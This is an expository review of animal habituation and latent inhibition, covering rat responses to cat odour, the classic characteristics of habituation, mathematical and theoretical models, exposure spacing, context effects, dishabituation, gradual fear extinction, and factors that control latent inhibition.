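# Habituation and latent inhibition: how safe exposure lowers caution, and when it should

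## Novelty, caution and the two effects of safe exposure

Habituation and latent inhibition are two effects of harmless experience on an animal. When an animal repeatedly meets the same sound, smell or object and nothing follows, its reaction usually weakens, which is called habituation. The same experience can also make the animal slower to learn later that the sound, smell or object signals danger or food, which is called latent inhibition. The two are easy to confuse because one treatment often produces both.

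Rats' reactions to the smell of cats are a good example. Dielenberg, Hunt and McGregor (2001), in *'When a rat smells a cat'*, put laboratory rats into an open arena for 20 minutes with a small wooden box to hide in and a fabric collar that a domestic cat had worn. The rats spent more than 87% of the time in the box, compared with less than 20% when the collar was unworn. In *Defensive Aggregation (Huddling) in Rattus Norvegicus toward Predator Odor*, rats exposed to cat fur groomed less and stayed immobile for longer in the first ten minutes than rats that were not. Staples, McGregor and Hunt, in *Long-lasting FosB/ΔFosB immunoreactivity in the rat brain after repeated cat odor exposure*, gave rats a worn collar, with no cat present, for three one-hour sessions 48 hours apart. At first the rats touched the collar less than control rats touched a clean one, retreated more and left more faecal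 pellets, a usual sign of fear. These defensive responses changed with repeated exposure, and the researchers describe the change as an adaptation.

After some weeks of daily visits to the collar, one of these rats might walk past it without pausing. Its reaction would be visibly weaker, and it might also have become slower to learn about this particular smell, which nobody could see until the smell began to predict something. An experimenter could test for slower learning by following the smell with a mild shock and counting how many pairings the rat needs before it fears the smell, compared with a rat that has never met it. A real experiment would start with a smell that rats do not fear, because a newcomer that hides from cat odour at once gives no clean baseline. The weaker reaction puts the rat at risk on the day a cat comes and, if it survives, slower learning leaves it at risk in the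 days that follow.

### The novelty response and how it habituates

In this literature, a stimulus is anything an animal can detect, and a response is whatever the animal does about it, from fleeing to a change in heart rate. The novelty response is the extra wariness, attention or avoidance that a stimulus, place or situation provokes because it is new. Some of it looks more like curiosity than fear. For example, mice breathe faster to sniff an unfamiliar odour. *Experience shapes the transformation of olfactory representations along the cortico-hippocampal pathway* reports that this extra sniffing faded within a single session. After three presentations, the researchers could not distinguish the mice's breathing in response to new odours from their breathing in response to familiar ones.

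Fear of novelty is called neophobia. Greggor, Clayton and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative cognition for conservationists*, use the word for negative emotional responses to novel cues, and note that how much an animal avoids such cues depends on its species, temperament, stage of development and experience. Experience with other things can affect how an animal responds to something new. In *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, fish that had repeatedly met chemical alarm cues, which signal predation, moved less in an unfamiliar tank and reacted more fearfully to the odour of an unfamiliar predator. An animal therefore already has some level of caution when it first meets something new, and harmless encounters then change that level.

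Here, a harmless encounter is one in which an animal meets a stimulus and neither harm nor reward follows. Habituation is a weakening of the response to a repeated stimulus that is not caused by tired senses or muscles. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) gives the standard modern description, which updated the field's two most cited accounts, from 1966 and 1970. *Habituation to pain*, a review of human studies, lists "adaptation", "extinction" and "fatigue" among the names earlier writers used. All three words now refer to other things, so older papers need some care.

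An animal can stop reacting without having learned anything, through sensory adaptation (a loss of sensitivity in the sense organs) or motor fatigue (exhaustion of the muscles that carry out the response). A strong, unrelated stimulus distinguishes these from habituation better than rest does, because tired muscles and habituated responses both recover with rest. The partial return of a habituated response after time without the stimulus is called spontaneous recovery. In *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations*, fruit flies jumped at an odour, then jumped less and less as it was repeated. After the experimenters shook them hard in a laboratory mixer, the flies jumped at the odour more than flies that had only rested. Shaking does not refresh a tired muscle, so the flies must still have been able to smell the odour and to jump. The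 return of a habituated response after a strong, unrelated stimulus is called dishabituation.

### Conditioning and latent inhibition

Latent inhibition can be seen only in later learning, which is nearly always conditioning. An experimenter presents a neutral signal, such as a tone, and follows it with something that matters to the animal without any training, such as food, a mild electric shock to the feet or an injection that causes nausea. After some pairings, the animal responds to the signal alone. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that had reliably come before food, and a rat that has received shocks after a tone freezes when it hears the tone. The signal is the conditioned stimulus, the shock or food is the unconditioned stimulus, and the learned response to the signal is the conditioned response. Animals connect nausea with a taste more easily than with a light, as Greggor and colleagues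 point out, so experimenters who use illness mostly use flavours as signals.

Experimenters often measure fear of a signal by how much the signal interrupts drinking. A thirsty rat licks steadily at a water spout but stops when it hears a tone it fears. The experimenter divides the number of licks during the tone by the total number during the tone and an equally long period just before it. A rat that ignores the tone scores 0.5, and a rat that stops drinking altogether scores 0. Plotting the score over successive pairings shows how fast the rat learns.

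To demonstrate latent inhibition, an experimenter takes two groups of animals. One hears a tone many times with no consequence, and the other spends the same time in the same chamber without it. Both groups then receive identical pairings of tone and shock, and the group that had already heard the tone learns to fear it more slowly. *Human latent inhibition* traces the first such experiments to Lubow and Moore, who were trying to explain why rats that had explored a maze without reward sometimes learned it faster once there was food in it, and sometimes more slowly. They replaced the maze with a single stimulus, hypothesizing that an animal learns some response to a stimulus during unrewarded exposure and that this response then interferes with learning a new one.

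Later theorists have often described latent inhibition in terms of associability, meaning how readily a stimulus enters into new learning. In formal models, associability is a learning rate specific to each stimulus, and on this view uneventful exposure lowers that rate. Other theorists attribute the effect to competition in memory between "tone, then nothing" and "tone, then shock".

Habituation can be mistaken for latent inhibition in such an experiment. If the tone is loud enough to startle, rats that have never heard it stop drinking on the first pairing, before any shock arrives, while rats that know it keep drinking. This gap looks like a difference in learning, though neither group has been shocked yet. An experimenter who tests the animals only at the end, after one or two pairings, cannot tell how much of the difference is due to habituation. Experimenters can avoid this problem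 by recording how the animals react to the tone during exposure and again on the first pairing, or by choosing a signal so mild that animals new to it barely react. Exposure to such a signal can still slow conditioning, even though there was almost no reaction for habituation to reduce, which is a good reason to treat the two effects as separate.

### Extinction and learned safety

Two other kinds of learning also make a frightened animal calmer. One is extinction, in which an animal has learned that a signal predicts an outcome, the experimenter stops delivering the outcome, and the learned response declines. *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction* distinguishes extinction from habituation by the animal's history. A person who sits beside a highway and soon stops noticing the cars has habituated, because the reaction to the noise was unlearned and the noise had never signaled anything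 in particular. A rat that used to receive a shock after a tone undergoes extinction when it hears the tone fifty times without a shock.

Latent inhibition and extinction both involve presenting the signal with nothing after it, before the shocks in latent inhibition and after them in extinction. The order matters a good deal for caution, because extinction does not return the rat to the state of one that was never shocked. *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction* explains extinction as further learning, a kind of inhibition that depends on the circumstances in which it was learned. A rat that has undergone extinction has met the hazard at least once, an experience the habituated rat lacks.

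Learning that a signal predicts safety is also distinct from latent inhibition, despite that term's name. A true safety signal, or conditioned inhibitor, predicts that an expected harm will not come. Researchers usually create one by following a tone with shock except when a light accompanies the tone, so that the light comes to predict no shock. They use two tests to identify a safety signal. In the retardation test, they pair the stimulus with shock and see whether the animal is slow to fear it. In the summation test, they present it with a signal the animal already fears and see whether the fear drops. *Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure* reports that a merely familiar stimulus passes the retardation test but that several studies have not shown it to pass the summation test.

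At least one procedure blurs this line. In *Assessing the inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor in flavor-aversion learning*, Liberal, Rodríguez and Hall (2021) gave rats a flavour sixteen times with no ill effect. For some rats, it was mixed with a different new flavour each time. These rats were later slow to connect the familiar flavour with illness, just like rats that had tasted it sixteen times by itself. In a second experiment, the flavour that had been mixed with new ones did weaken the rats' learned avoidance of another flavour when the two were combined. One plausible reading is that each new flavour made the rats a little wary, nothing bad followed, and the familiar flavour was present every time. If so, an animal needs some expectation of harm before uneventful experience can teach it safety, and repeated exposure to something it hardly worries about is not enough.

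### Why animals relax

Wariness interferes with activities an organism needs to survive and reproduce. Predator odours make individual rats hide and also inhibit their foraging, feeding and reproduction, according to *Aggregation in quads but not pairs of rats exposed to cat odor* (2012). A rat that responded this way to every trace of cat, for as long as the trace lasted, would starve or leave no young. Organisms without a brain face the same trade-off. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) gives the examples of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that contracts when disturbed, and *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaflets when touched. A contracted *Stentor* feeds badly, and folded leaflets hamper photosynthesis. Both stop responding to repeated mild disturbance, and *Mimosa* reopens its leaflets even while rain is hitting them.

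Neophobia, the avoidance of new things, also keeps animals away from new food. *Environmental enrichment influences the relationship between lateralization and neophobia in zebrafish larvae* describes the tradeoff as a lower risk of predation against missed chances to exploit new resources. Most new things are harmless, so most of an animal's wariness toward them has no benefit.

The wariness is still reasonable, because the possible losses are so unequal. Let *p* be the chance that a new thing will do harm on this encounter, *L* the loss if it does and *c* the loss from keeping away. Keeping away is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. With invented numbers, if *L* is 1,000 times the loss from one missed meal, an animal should keep away from anything with more than a one in 1,000 chance of harming it, even if 99 out of 100 such retreats turn out to be pointless. Sherratt,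 Dewan and Skelhorn (2023), in *The optimal time to approach an unfamiliar object*, built a mathematical model on this reasoning: the longer an unfamiliar object goes without attacking, the less dangerous the observer takes it to be, until the expected benefit of approaching outweighs the risk. Habituation then seems sensible, provided that the evidence justifies how fast the estimate of *p* falls.

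### A hazard that has not struck yet

The recurring difficulty is whether the estimate should fall. A hazard is a possible source of harm, whether or not it has caused any yet, and its strike rate is the chance that one exposure to it causes harm. A thing that can never hurt the animal has a strike rate of zero, but something that hurts it once in 500 encounters will often give it the same experience for the first few hundred. A laboratory rat smells cat and no cat arrives, while a rat in an alley may smell cat for a week and see none because the cat has been hunting two streets away. Their histories match so far, and any process that uses only the history has to treat the two cases alike.

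Animals that live with cats do seem to relax. The wild urban rats in *Are physiological and behavioural responses to stressors displayed concordantly* reacted to cat cues much more mildly than laboratory rats had in earlier studies, and partly habituated overnight. The comparison is loose because some of the laboratory rats had faced a live cat, which probably alarms a rat more than its smell does. The finding also does not show whether the wild rats were wrong to relax.

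Any difference between the two rats must come from something other than their quiet encounters, possibly from how suspicious each was at the start. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* models mice investigating a new object as differing in their prior belief about how hazardous it is and in how heavily they weigh the worst outcomes. Two mice with the same uneventful history can therefore behave differently, and each can be right to do so given its own prior and weighting. How much a given number of quiet encounters should change such a belief can be calculated, and for rare hazards the change is often very small.

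Artificial agents, such as programs that carry out tasks on a computer for a user, face the same problem when they check, slow down or ask for help before acting in unfamiliar situations. If this caution falls with every uneventful run, it will fall just as readily around a hazard that has not yet caused harm as in a safe situation.

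## How habituation reduces a response

How far an animal's caution falls with repeated uneventful exposure, and how much of it returns, depends on how often the stimulus occurs, how strong it is and where the animal encounters it. Thompson and Spencer listed nine such regularities in 1966. Rankin and colleagues met in August 2007 to review the list, changed little and added a tenth. The regularities describe behaviour without specifying a mechanism, so any theory of habituation has to reproduce them.

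### The ten characteristics

With repetition, a response falls towards a floor, or asymptote, which may be zero or well above it. The fall is often exponential, with large drops early on and smaller ones later. Some responses grow for a few trials before they decline, which researchers attribute to sensitisation, a general rise in responsiveness that strong or arousing stimuli produce. Exposures still have an effect after the response reaches its floor. If two animals have stopped reacting and one then gets fifty more exposures, the two will look the same, but the response of the animal with extra exposures may take longer to return. Anyone who judges by behaviour alone will underestimate how much caution that animal has lost.

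When the stimulus stops, the response recovers at least partly. Over several rounds of exposure and rest, the response falls faster or further each time. Some schedules reduce the response for hours, days or weeks. This is long-term habituation, which Rankin and colleagues added to the list. On this pattern, a rat that smelled cat for an hour every Monday would regain some wariness between exposures, but less as the weeks went by.

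Frequent exposure usually reduces a response faster or further than infrequent exposure, but the response also recovers faster afterwards. Responses to weak stimuli fade quickly, while very intense stimuli may keep producing the full response. Continuing to respond to intense stimuli gives an animal some protection, since a loud crash or a large looming shape is more often dangerous than a faint rustle. It gives no protection against hazards signaled only by weak stimuli, such as the smell of a distant cat.

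Habituation is also partly specific to the stimulus. Sharpless and Jasper repeatedly played sleeping cats a tone of 500 cycles per second until it no longer aroused their brain activity. A tone of 1,000 cycles then caused strong arousal, but a tone of 600 cycles caused none. A stimulus that closely resembles a familiar one therefore also gets a reduced response, whether or not it is equally safe.

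The last two characteristics concern dishabituation, which shaking produced in the fruit flies. Each time the experimenter repeats the restoring stimulus, it brings back less of the response. A siren that goes off every day will eventually do little to renew people's attention to familiar risks.

### A one-line model

Stanley published an equation in 1976 that reproduces the fall and the recovery:

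τ dy/dt = α(y₀ − y) − S

Here *y* is the current strength of the response, *y₀* is its strength before any exposure, and *S* is the strength of the stimulus. The stimulus pushes the response down, while a pull back towards *y₀* grows as the response gets further from *y₀*. *α* sets the strength of that pull, and *τ* sets how slowly the response changes.

Suppose *y₀* = 1, *α* = 1.05, *S* = 1 and *τ* = 3.33. At the start *y* equals *y₀*, so there is no upward pull and the response begins to fall at 1/3.33, or 0.30 per unit of time. It levels off at about 0.05, where the two forces balance because 1.05 × (1 − *y*) = 1. The solution is *y* = 1 − 0.952 × (1 − e^(−0.315*t*)), so the response is 0.42 after three units of time and 0.09 after ten. If the stimulus then stops, *S* becomes 0 and only the upward pull remains. A response starting from 0.05 climbs back to 0.63 after three units and 0.96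 after ten.

The equation also reproduces the effect of frequency. If the stimulus is repeatedly on for one unit of time and off for one unit, the response at the start of each presentation settles at about 0.60. With nine units off between presentations, it settles at about 0.98, which is hardly any habituation.

The equation gets intensity wrong. Halving the stimulus to *S* = 0.5 raises the floor from 0.05 to 0.52, so a weak stimulus loses less of its effect than a strong one, the opposite of what Thompson and Spencer listed. The equation also keeps no record of past exposures apart from *y*. Once *y* has climbed back to 1, the next series of exposures runs exactly like the first, with no faster decline and no long-term habituation. Extra exposures at the floor change nothing. The equation has no term for the place or for other stimuli, so a modeller who wants dishabituation has to reset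 *y* by hand. Robot builders have adopted the equation because it is simple, and their robots have the same flaws unless the builders fix them.

### Four explanations of the decline

Evgeny Sokolov studied the orienting response, the turn towards a new stimulus and the accompanying changes in heart rate and skin conductance. He proposed that the brain builds a model of a repeated stimulus and compares each new input with it. A mismatch triggers the orienting response, and a match inhibits it. The response declines because the model improves with repetition. Any noticeable change should therefore bring the response back, even if it makes the stimulus weaker or alters only its timing.

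An experiment on startle, the fast whole-body flinch at a sudden noise, fits this prediction. In *Timing of the Acoustic Startle Response in Mice*, mice heard 100 startling sounds ten seconds apart, and their startle habituated. When the interval changed to five or fifteen seconds, the startle returned on the first trial. Simple recovery could explain the return at fifteen seconds but not at five, when the response had less time to recover. The mice had apparently learned when to expect the sound.

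Sokolov's theory explains recovery during rest less well. If the stored model fades, the response should recover, but a model that fades within minutes cannot also explain habituation that lasts for weeks. The model originally held only the features of the stimulus, so the theory did not predict that a change of place would affect the response. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, point out that the theory could predict this if the model also included some of the surroundings.

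Groves and Thompson's dual-process theory of 1970 came from recordings in cats whose spinal cords had been cut off from the brain. Some neurons responded less each time the stimulus was repeated, while others responded more at first and then less. Groves and Thompson took these to belong to two systems that together determine the response. One is the direct pathway from stimulus to response, which weakens with use. The other sets the animal's general arousal, which strong stimuli raise. A weak stimulus barely affects arousal, so the response declines, while a strong one makes the response rise and then fall. Prescott (1998), in *Interactions between Depression and Facilitation within Neural Networks*, adds that a strong enough stimulus can cause lasting sensitisation instead of habituation.

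The theory explains the effects of stimulus intensity better than the other three. It treats dishabituation as arousal added to a response that is still habituated, so the effect should fade as the arousal does. Stahlman, Chan and colleagues (2011), in *Auditory stimulation dishabituates anti-predator escape behavior in hermit crabs (Coenobita clypeatus)*, cite later evidence that complicates this account, because it indicates that dishabituation and sensitisation rely on different neurochemical mechanisms. Hall and Rodríguez (2017), in *Habituation and Conditioning*, object that the theory's account of habituation itself does little more than restate the observation that a repeated stimulus becomes less effective. The theory also has no link between the stimulus and the place, and *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior* notes that it does not explicitly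 predict context-specific long-term habituation.

Allan Wagner explained habituation by proposing that a stimulus has less effect when the animal's short-term memory already holds a representation of it, a state he called priming. A recent presentation of the stimulus can cause priming, and so can a place that the animal associates with it. Wagner named the mathematical version of this theory SOP, for "sometimes opponent processes". Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) simulated it in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*.

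In SOP, the memory of a stimulus consists of many elements. Each element is inactive, in primary activity or in a refractory state, and in these simulations only primary activity produces the response. In the standard simulation, a brief stimulus moves 80% of the inactive elements into primary activity. At each later moment, 10% of the elements in primary activity become refractory, and 2% of the refractory elements become inactive again. The stimulus can activate only inactive elements. If it comes again 32 moments later, about half the elements are still refractory, so the peak response is about half as high as before. Around moment 250, nearly all the elements are inactive again and the response has recovered.

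Wagner proposed that habituation lasts from one session to the next because the animal associates the stimulus with the place. When the animal returns, the place moves some of the stimulus's elements straight from the inactive to the refractory state, so fewer are available when the stimulus comes. The association can keep growing after the visible response has stopped falling. In one simulation, the response was almost the same on the tenth presentation as on the fourth, but the longer training produced a lower response in the next session. In SOP, dishabituation occurs because memory has limited capacity, so a distracting stimulus speeds the first stimulus's elements through the refractory state and makes them available again sooner.

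Under SOP's learning rules, an animal that paid constant attention to a place would end up with no net association between the place and the stimulus. The place is present throughout a session, including the long gaps between stimuli, when the stimulus's elements are mostly refractory, which weakens the association. The modellers avoid this problem by assuming that each stimulus briefly disrupts the animal's processing of its surroundings. That assumption may well be true, but the theory's main prediction about long-term habituation depends on it.

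If a stimulus loses its effect because the animal expects it, the animal should habituate more to a stimulus that always follows a warning signal than to one that comes without warning. Hall and Rodríguez reviewed experiments that tested this directly and found no clear effect of the signal.

In their own explanation, a stimulus loses salience, its power to be noticed and evoke a response, when it occurs repeatedly and nothing follows it. Much of their evidence comes from rats' reluctance to eat or drink unfamiliar things. Rats drink more of a new flavour the second time they meet it, but the increase is smaller if they taste a different new flavour in between, and smaller still if that other flavour comes soon after the first. A familiar flavour in between does not disrupt habituation. In Wagner's own work on rabbits, a tone followed by a flash and touch continued to constrict the blood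 vessels of the ear more than a tone that occurred alone.

Wagner's theory could also explain these results, because the later event would interrupt the processing by which the animal links the stimulus to the place, so less habituation would last. The effect of a following event therefore does not by itself distinguish the two theories. They make different predictions when an animal spends time in the experimental chamber before it first meets the stimulus there. SOP does not predict any effect on later habituation, but crabs and nematode worms treated this way have shown weaker long-term habituation, though earthworms have not. In *The Sometimes Context-Specific Habituation*, Uribe-Bahamonde, Jorquera and Vogel (2021) concede that SOP would need further assumptions if the effect proves replicable, and name Hall and Rodríguez's approach as an alternative.

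Orienting responses fit the idea of salience loss less well. Rats turn towards a light less and less often even when food reliably follows it, although the decline is slower than when nothing does. If food follows the light only half of the time, at random, they keep turning towards the light. People's skin responses to a light that a tone sometimes followed showed the same pattern. Uncertainty about what comes next apparently maintains orienting, while defensive responses persist when something important reliably follows. Hall and Rodríguez therefore discuss separate rules for a stimulus's salience and its associability.

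The choice between these theories matters in practice for caution because they differ on whether an animal's relaxation depends on the stimulus having been safe. If Wagner is right, the animal relaxes because it expects the stimulus, even when the stimulus has had consequences. On Hall and Rodríguez's account, it relaxes because the stimulus has led to nothing, which is closer to inferring that the stimulus is harmless.

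### Crowded and spaced exposures

Widely spaced exposures often calm an animal more slowly than closely spaced ones, but with a longer-lasting effect. In an experiment published in 1970, Michael Davis exposed rats to 1,000 loud tones, either two or sixteen seconds apart. During training, the rats on the two-second schedule startled less. Davis then tested all the rats with the same mixture of intervals, a minute after training and again a day later. Both times, the rats trained on the sixteen-second schedule startled less.

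Without that shared test, the two-second schedule would have looked better. When a rat hears a tone every two seconds, its response depends both on what it has learned and on the tone it heard two seconds earlier, and the second effect disappears once the tones stop. Colwill, Lattal and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Habituation* that the decline during training is a poor measure of learning, and that experimenters who compare schedules need to give every group the same test afterwards.

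People show a similar pattern. In a study of 24 people's bodily orienting responses, exposures 20 seconds apart produced more habituation within the session than exposures 100 seconds apart, but less lasting habituation. According to Wagner's theory, this is because a stimulus stays undisturbed in short-term memory for longer when the gaps are long, so the animal has more chance to associate it with the surroundings and store the association. When the gap is short, the next exposure interrupts this process.

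Work on the crab *Chasmagnathus* suggests that the two kinds of training also involve different processes in cells. Dissegna and colleagues describe an experiment in which crabs habituated to a stimulus that normally makes them escape, with either 171 seconds or no gap between presentations. A change of surroundings restored the escape response only in the crabs trained with long gaps. A drug that blocks protein production impaired lasting habituation only after training with long gaps. The distinction is less clear in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Worms normally retain no long-term habituation to taps ten seconds apart, but they did when a distinctive chemical was present in both training and test.

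An animal that has a hundred uneventful exposures in one hour may look very calm by the end but be nearly as wary as ever the next day. If the same exposures are spread over weeks, the animal may never look as calm, but it may permanently lose more of its caution. Someone who wants to calm an animal temporarily, for instance while handling it, would therefore crowd the exposures together, and someone who wants it to stay cautious would avoid spacing them out.

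### Gradually rising intensity

In 1969, Davis and Wagner tested whether rats could get used to a very loud noise by starting with quieter ones. One group heard tones that rose gradually to 120 decibels, a second heard 120-decibel tones from the beginning, a third heard tones at a constant lower level, and a fourth heard the first group's tones in random order. When all four groups then heard 120-decibel tones, the group that had heard the gradual rise startled least.

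The result is surprising because the rats that heard 120 decibels all along had the most experience with the test stimulus, so simple practice would have favoured them. SOP in its basic form would also favour them, because stronger stimuli produce more learning in it. In a simulation by Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues, a strong stimulus lost less of its effect than a weak one within the session, but when both groups later met the same medium stimulus, the group trained with the strong one responded less.

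Sensitisation is a plausible explanation for the difference. A rat that hears 120 decibels at the start is badly alarmed, and the alarm adds to its later reactions and perhaps becomes associated with the place. A rat whose tones rise in small steps is never startled much. Sokolov's theory would explain the difference in a similar way, since each tone would differ only slightly from the model the rat had built from the previous ones. Average loudness cannot explain the difference, because the random group heard the same intensities as the gradual group.

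This matters because dangers often grow gradually. If louder noises had signaled greater danger, the rats that heard the noise rise step by step would have been the least prepared for the loudest one. Their final reaction would have reflected the small difference between one tone and the next, even though the danger had grown much greater since the beginning.

### Habituation in a new place

If animals associate a harmless stimulus with the place where they met it, they should become wary of it again elsewhere. Experimenters mainly test this by moving the animal to a different chamber to see whether the response returns, or by leaving it in the original chamber without the stimulus. This second method should extinguish the association between place and stimulus, much as playing a tone without shocks extinguishes fear of the tone, so the response should return when the stimulus is presented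 there again.

Most of the evidence supports this prediction. Uribe-Bahamonde, Jorquera and Vogel count 47 positive results among the 60 studies that Dissegna and colleagues reviewed. For example, newborn chicks running in a wheel stop when they hear a loud sound, and the pause shortens with repetition. In a different setting the pause returned, to a degree that depended on how many features the two settings shared. Even chicks that had heard the sound in the egg later reacted less than untrained chicks, though more than chicks trained and tested in the same wheel.

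Startle is the main exception, because its habituation can carry over to a new place. In *Contextual control of long-term habituation in rats*, Jordan, Strasser and McHale (2000) habituated rats to a sound in their home cages and then tested them in an experimental chamber, where their startle was still reduced. But rats that had stopped interrupting their drinking when they heard the sound at home interrupted it again in the chamber. Since the same animals gave both results in some experiments, the difference must come from the kind of response. In another experiment, 27 exposures to the chamber without the sound brought back both the interruption of drinking and the rats' orienting towards the sound. Marlin and Miller also found no effect of place on startle, and in humans, heart-rate acceleration depended on context but startle did not.

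Jordan and colleagues suggest that startle, which begins about 10 milliseconds after a sound and peaks at about 50, may be too fast for the surroundings to influence. If so, the effects of harmless experience on a reflex would persist wherever the animal went, while the effects on slower behaviour, such as pausing to check, would depend more on where it was. A rat could flinch less at a noise in an unfamiliar alley and still stop eating to find out what made it. An observer who measured only the flinch would wrongly conclude that the rat was no longer cautious.

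Some of the positive results could instead arise because a new place can make an animal jumpy about everything. Hall and Channell's rats stopped orienting towards a flashing light, then started again when the experimenters moved them to a new chamber. Rats that had already had time to explore the new chamber did not start again. Many later experiments therefore let animals get used to the new chamber before the test. The extinction procedure avoids the problem because it tests animals in a familiar chamber.

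The distinction affects how long the animal stays protected. If its renewed wariness comes from the strangeness of the place, it will fade as the animal explores, even if the stimulus never appears there. But if the animal is wary because it hasn't associated the stimulus with the new place, it can get used to the place and still react when the stimulus first appears.

Whether habituation carries over to a new place may also depend on what the stimulus means to the animal. Evans and Hammond found that rats that had stopped interrupting their drinking when they heard another rat's distress squeal began interrupting it again in a new place, but rats habituated to an artificial sound with similar acoustics did not. This makes sense because a squeal that meant nothing in one place might well mean danger in another. The evidence in people is weaker and mixed. Changing the background image on a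 screen or the furniture in the room did not bring back people's habituated skin responses, but a new background did make a sudden flash capture their attention again.

### What brings a response back at once

A change of place can restore an animal's caution, but a dishabituating stimulus can restore it immediately without the animal moving, provided the stimulus is strong enough. Stahlman and colleagues clamped Caribbean hermit crabs in front of a monitor on which the image of a hawk grew and descended for 15 seconds. The crabs withdrew into their shells at first but stopped after at most ten showings. When the experimenters then played ten seconds of white noise at 89 decibels and showed the hawk again five seconds later, only 2 of the 13 crabs withdrew.

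In a second experiment the noise lasted 50 seconds at 95 decibels, and a control group sat in silence for the same total time. Eight of the ten crabs that heard the noise withdrew from the hawk, compared with one of nine in the silent group, so a minute's rest was not responsible. The groups were small, and because the noise was both longer and louder than before, the experiment cannot show which change mattered. All the crabs had also habituated before the noise, so it may have restored the lost response or made them jumpier in general.

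The effect of a noise depends on its timing as well as its strength. A loud noise that has just ended can make an animal more careful, while one that is still going on may make it less so. In earlier work from the same laboratory, crabs hid from the hawk more slowly when the noise had started 90 seconds before the hawk appeared and continued alongside it than when it had started only 10 seconds before. The researchers attribute this to distraction, since a crab attending to a noise has less attention left for a hawk.

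Alarms used to keep caution up would have to avoid both problems. They would have to stop before the hazard appeared, and they would have to be rare, because dishabituation itself wears off with repetition. In SOP, this happens partly because the animal comes to associate the alarm with the place and so expects it.

### Gradual extinction of learned fear

After an animal has been hurt, harmless experience can reduce its fear, a process called extinction, but the fear often returns with time or after a reminder of the harm. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) models the rat as trying to work out which hidden situation, or latent cause, it is in. Causes differ in how likely they are to produce tones and shocks. On every trial, the rat judges which cause is active from how likely each one was beforehand and how well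 it fits what just happened, then updates what it has learned about that cause.

Suppose a rat has had three pairings of tone and shock and attributes them all to one cause. With Song and colleagues' parameters, that cause has a tendency of about 0.79 to produce shock, while a new cause starts at 0.05. A tone without a shock then fits a new cause about three times as well as the old one. The rat concludes that the situation has changed and learns that the new situation is safe, but its knowledge of the old one doesn't change. When it hears the tone a month later, either situation may apply, so some of its fear returns.

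Gershman and colleagues had used this reasoning to design a slower kind of extinction. Rats received three pairings of tone and shock, and a day later they heard the tone 24 more times. In standard extinction, none of these tones came with a shock. In gradual extinction, shocks came on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so they became rarer and then stopped. A third group received the same number of shocks in an order that made them more frequent over time, which differed from the gradual order on only two trials. Fear returned less in the gradual group than in the other two, both after a 30-day wait and after two reminder shocks.

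In the model, a shock on the first extinction trial fits the old cause more than twenty times as well as a new one, so the rat continues to update what it knows about the dangerous situation. As shocks become rarer, it learns that the same situation has become safer. Occasional shocks are not enough by themselves, because extinction worked much worse when shocks became more frequent instead. The original latent-cause model could not explain this difference, so Song and colleagues had to add several assumptions, including that rats settle on their single best explanation between sessions and forget how uncertain they were. Even then, the model reproduces the differences between groups but not the actual amount of freezing. Gradual extinction has also worked in people, so the finding is better supported than any particular explanation of it.

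A therapist treating a phobia wants the fear to stay away, and so has good reason to prefer the gradual method. But the return of fear after ordinary extinction is useful to an animal whose predator has only moved to the next valley, because the animal still remembers the danger when the predator comes back. The gradual method works by changing that memory, so it would leave the animal less prepared for the predator's return.

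## How latent inhibition slows later learning

Extinction weakens a fear that an animal has already learned, but harmless exposure to a stimulus beforehand can make the animal slower to learn to fear it. In 1959, Lubow and Moore showed sheep and goats a visual stimulus ten times with nothing following it. They then paired this stimulus and a new one, each separately, with a shock to the leg, and counted the pairings until the animals reliably lifted the leg when the stimulus appeared. *Human latent inhibition* reports that the animals needed 26 pairings for the familiar stimulus and 19 for the new one.

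The effect can be much larger. In a similar experiment that Sokolov and Paramonova had published three years earlier, children heard a tone and then a command to raise a hand. Weiss and Brown (1974) report in *Latent Inhibition* that children new to the tone learned to raise a hand at the tone after two or three pairings, while children who had heard it before the pairings began needed more than sixty.

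To test their idea that a response learned during exposure interferes with later learning, Lubow and Moore used stimuli that already made the animals lift the leg during exposure, which should have removed any conflict. The animals still learned more slowly. Later experimenters found the same slowing when rabbits learned to blink and when rats learned to fear a tone or avoid a taste. It is hard to think of one movement that would interfere with all of these, and most explanations since then have concerned attention or memory.

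### What controls the size of the effect

In the experiments Weiss and Brown reviewed, ten was the smallest number of exposures that slowed learning, and in other experiments five or ten had no effect. More exposures usually slow learning more. Forty had a larger effect than twenty on leg-lifting, and 1,300 had a larger effect than 100 on rabbits' blinking. But in one experiment, 280 exposures had no effect on rabbits. Even the rabbits new to the stimulus needed more than 500 pairings to learn in that experiment. Weiss and Brown suggest that when a task is this hard, the early pairings themselves act like uneventful exposures and slow both groups.

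A one-day delay between exposure and conditioning weakened latent inhibition in an experiment with 40 or 80 exposures but not in one with 550. If the number of exposures explains the difference, the effect of a long safe history fades more slowly than that of a short one. Different researchers ran the two experiments, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

Latent inhibition is also specific to the stimulus. Rats that had heard clicks learned about a tone at normal speed. Siegel exposed rabbits to one tone and then conditioned them with tones of various frequencies. They learned most slowly at the original frequency, and faster the further the frequency was from it. Place matters too, as it does for habituation. Animals that encountered the stimulus outside the conditioning chamber learned faster than those that encountered it inside, and in many later experiments a change of chamber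 between exposure and conditioning eliminated latent inhibition. An animal that has encountered a hazard without harm in one place may therefore learn about it at close to normal speed in another.

Rodríguez and Alonso found less latent inhibition when the unconditioned stimulus, the harm itself, was stronger, so a severe first strike may partly make up for a history of safety. Harm that comes before the safe exposure can also prevent the delay in learning. In an experiment on the nictitating membrane, a third eyelid that closes over the eye, animals learned about a stimulus much more slowly after 480 presentations of it alone. Animals that had received just three pairings of the stimulus with the unconditioned stimulus before those presentations showed no such delay.

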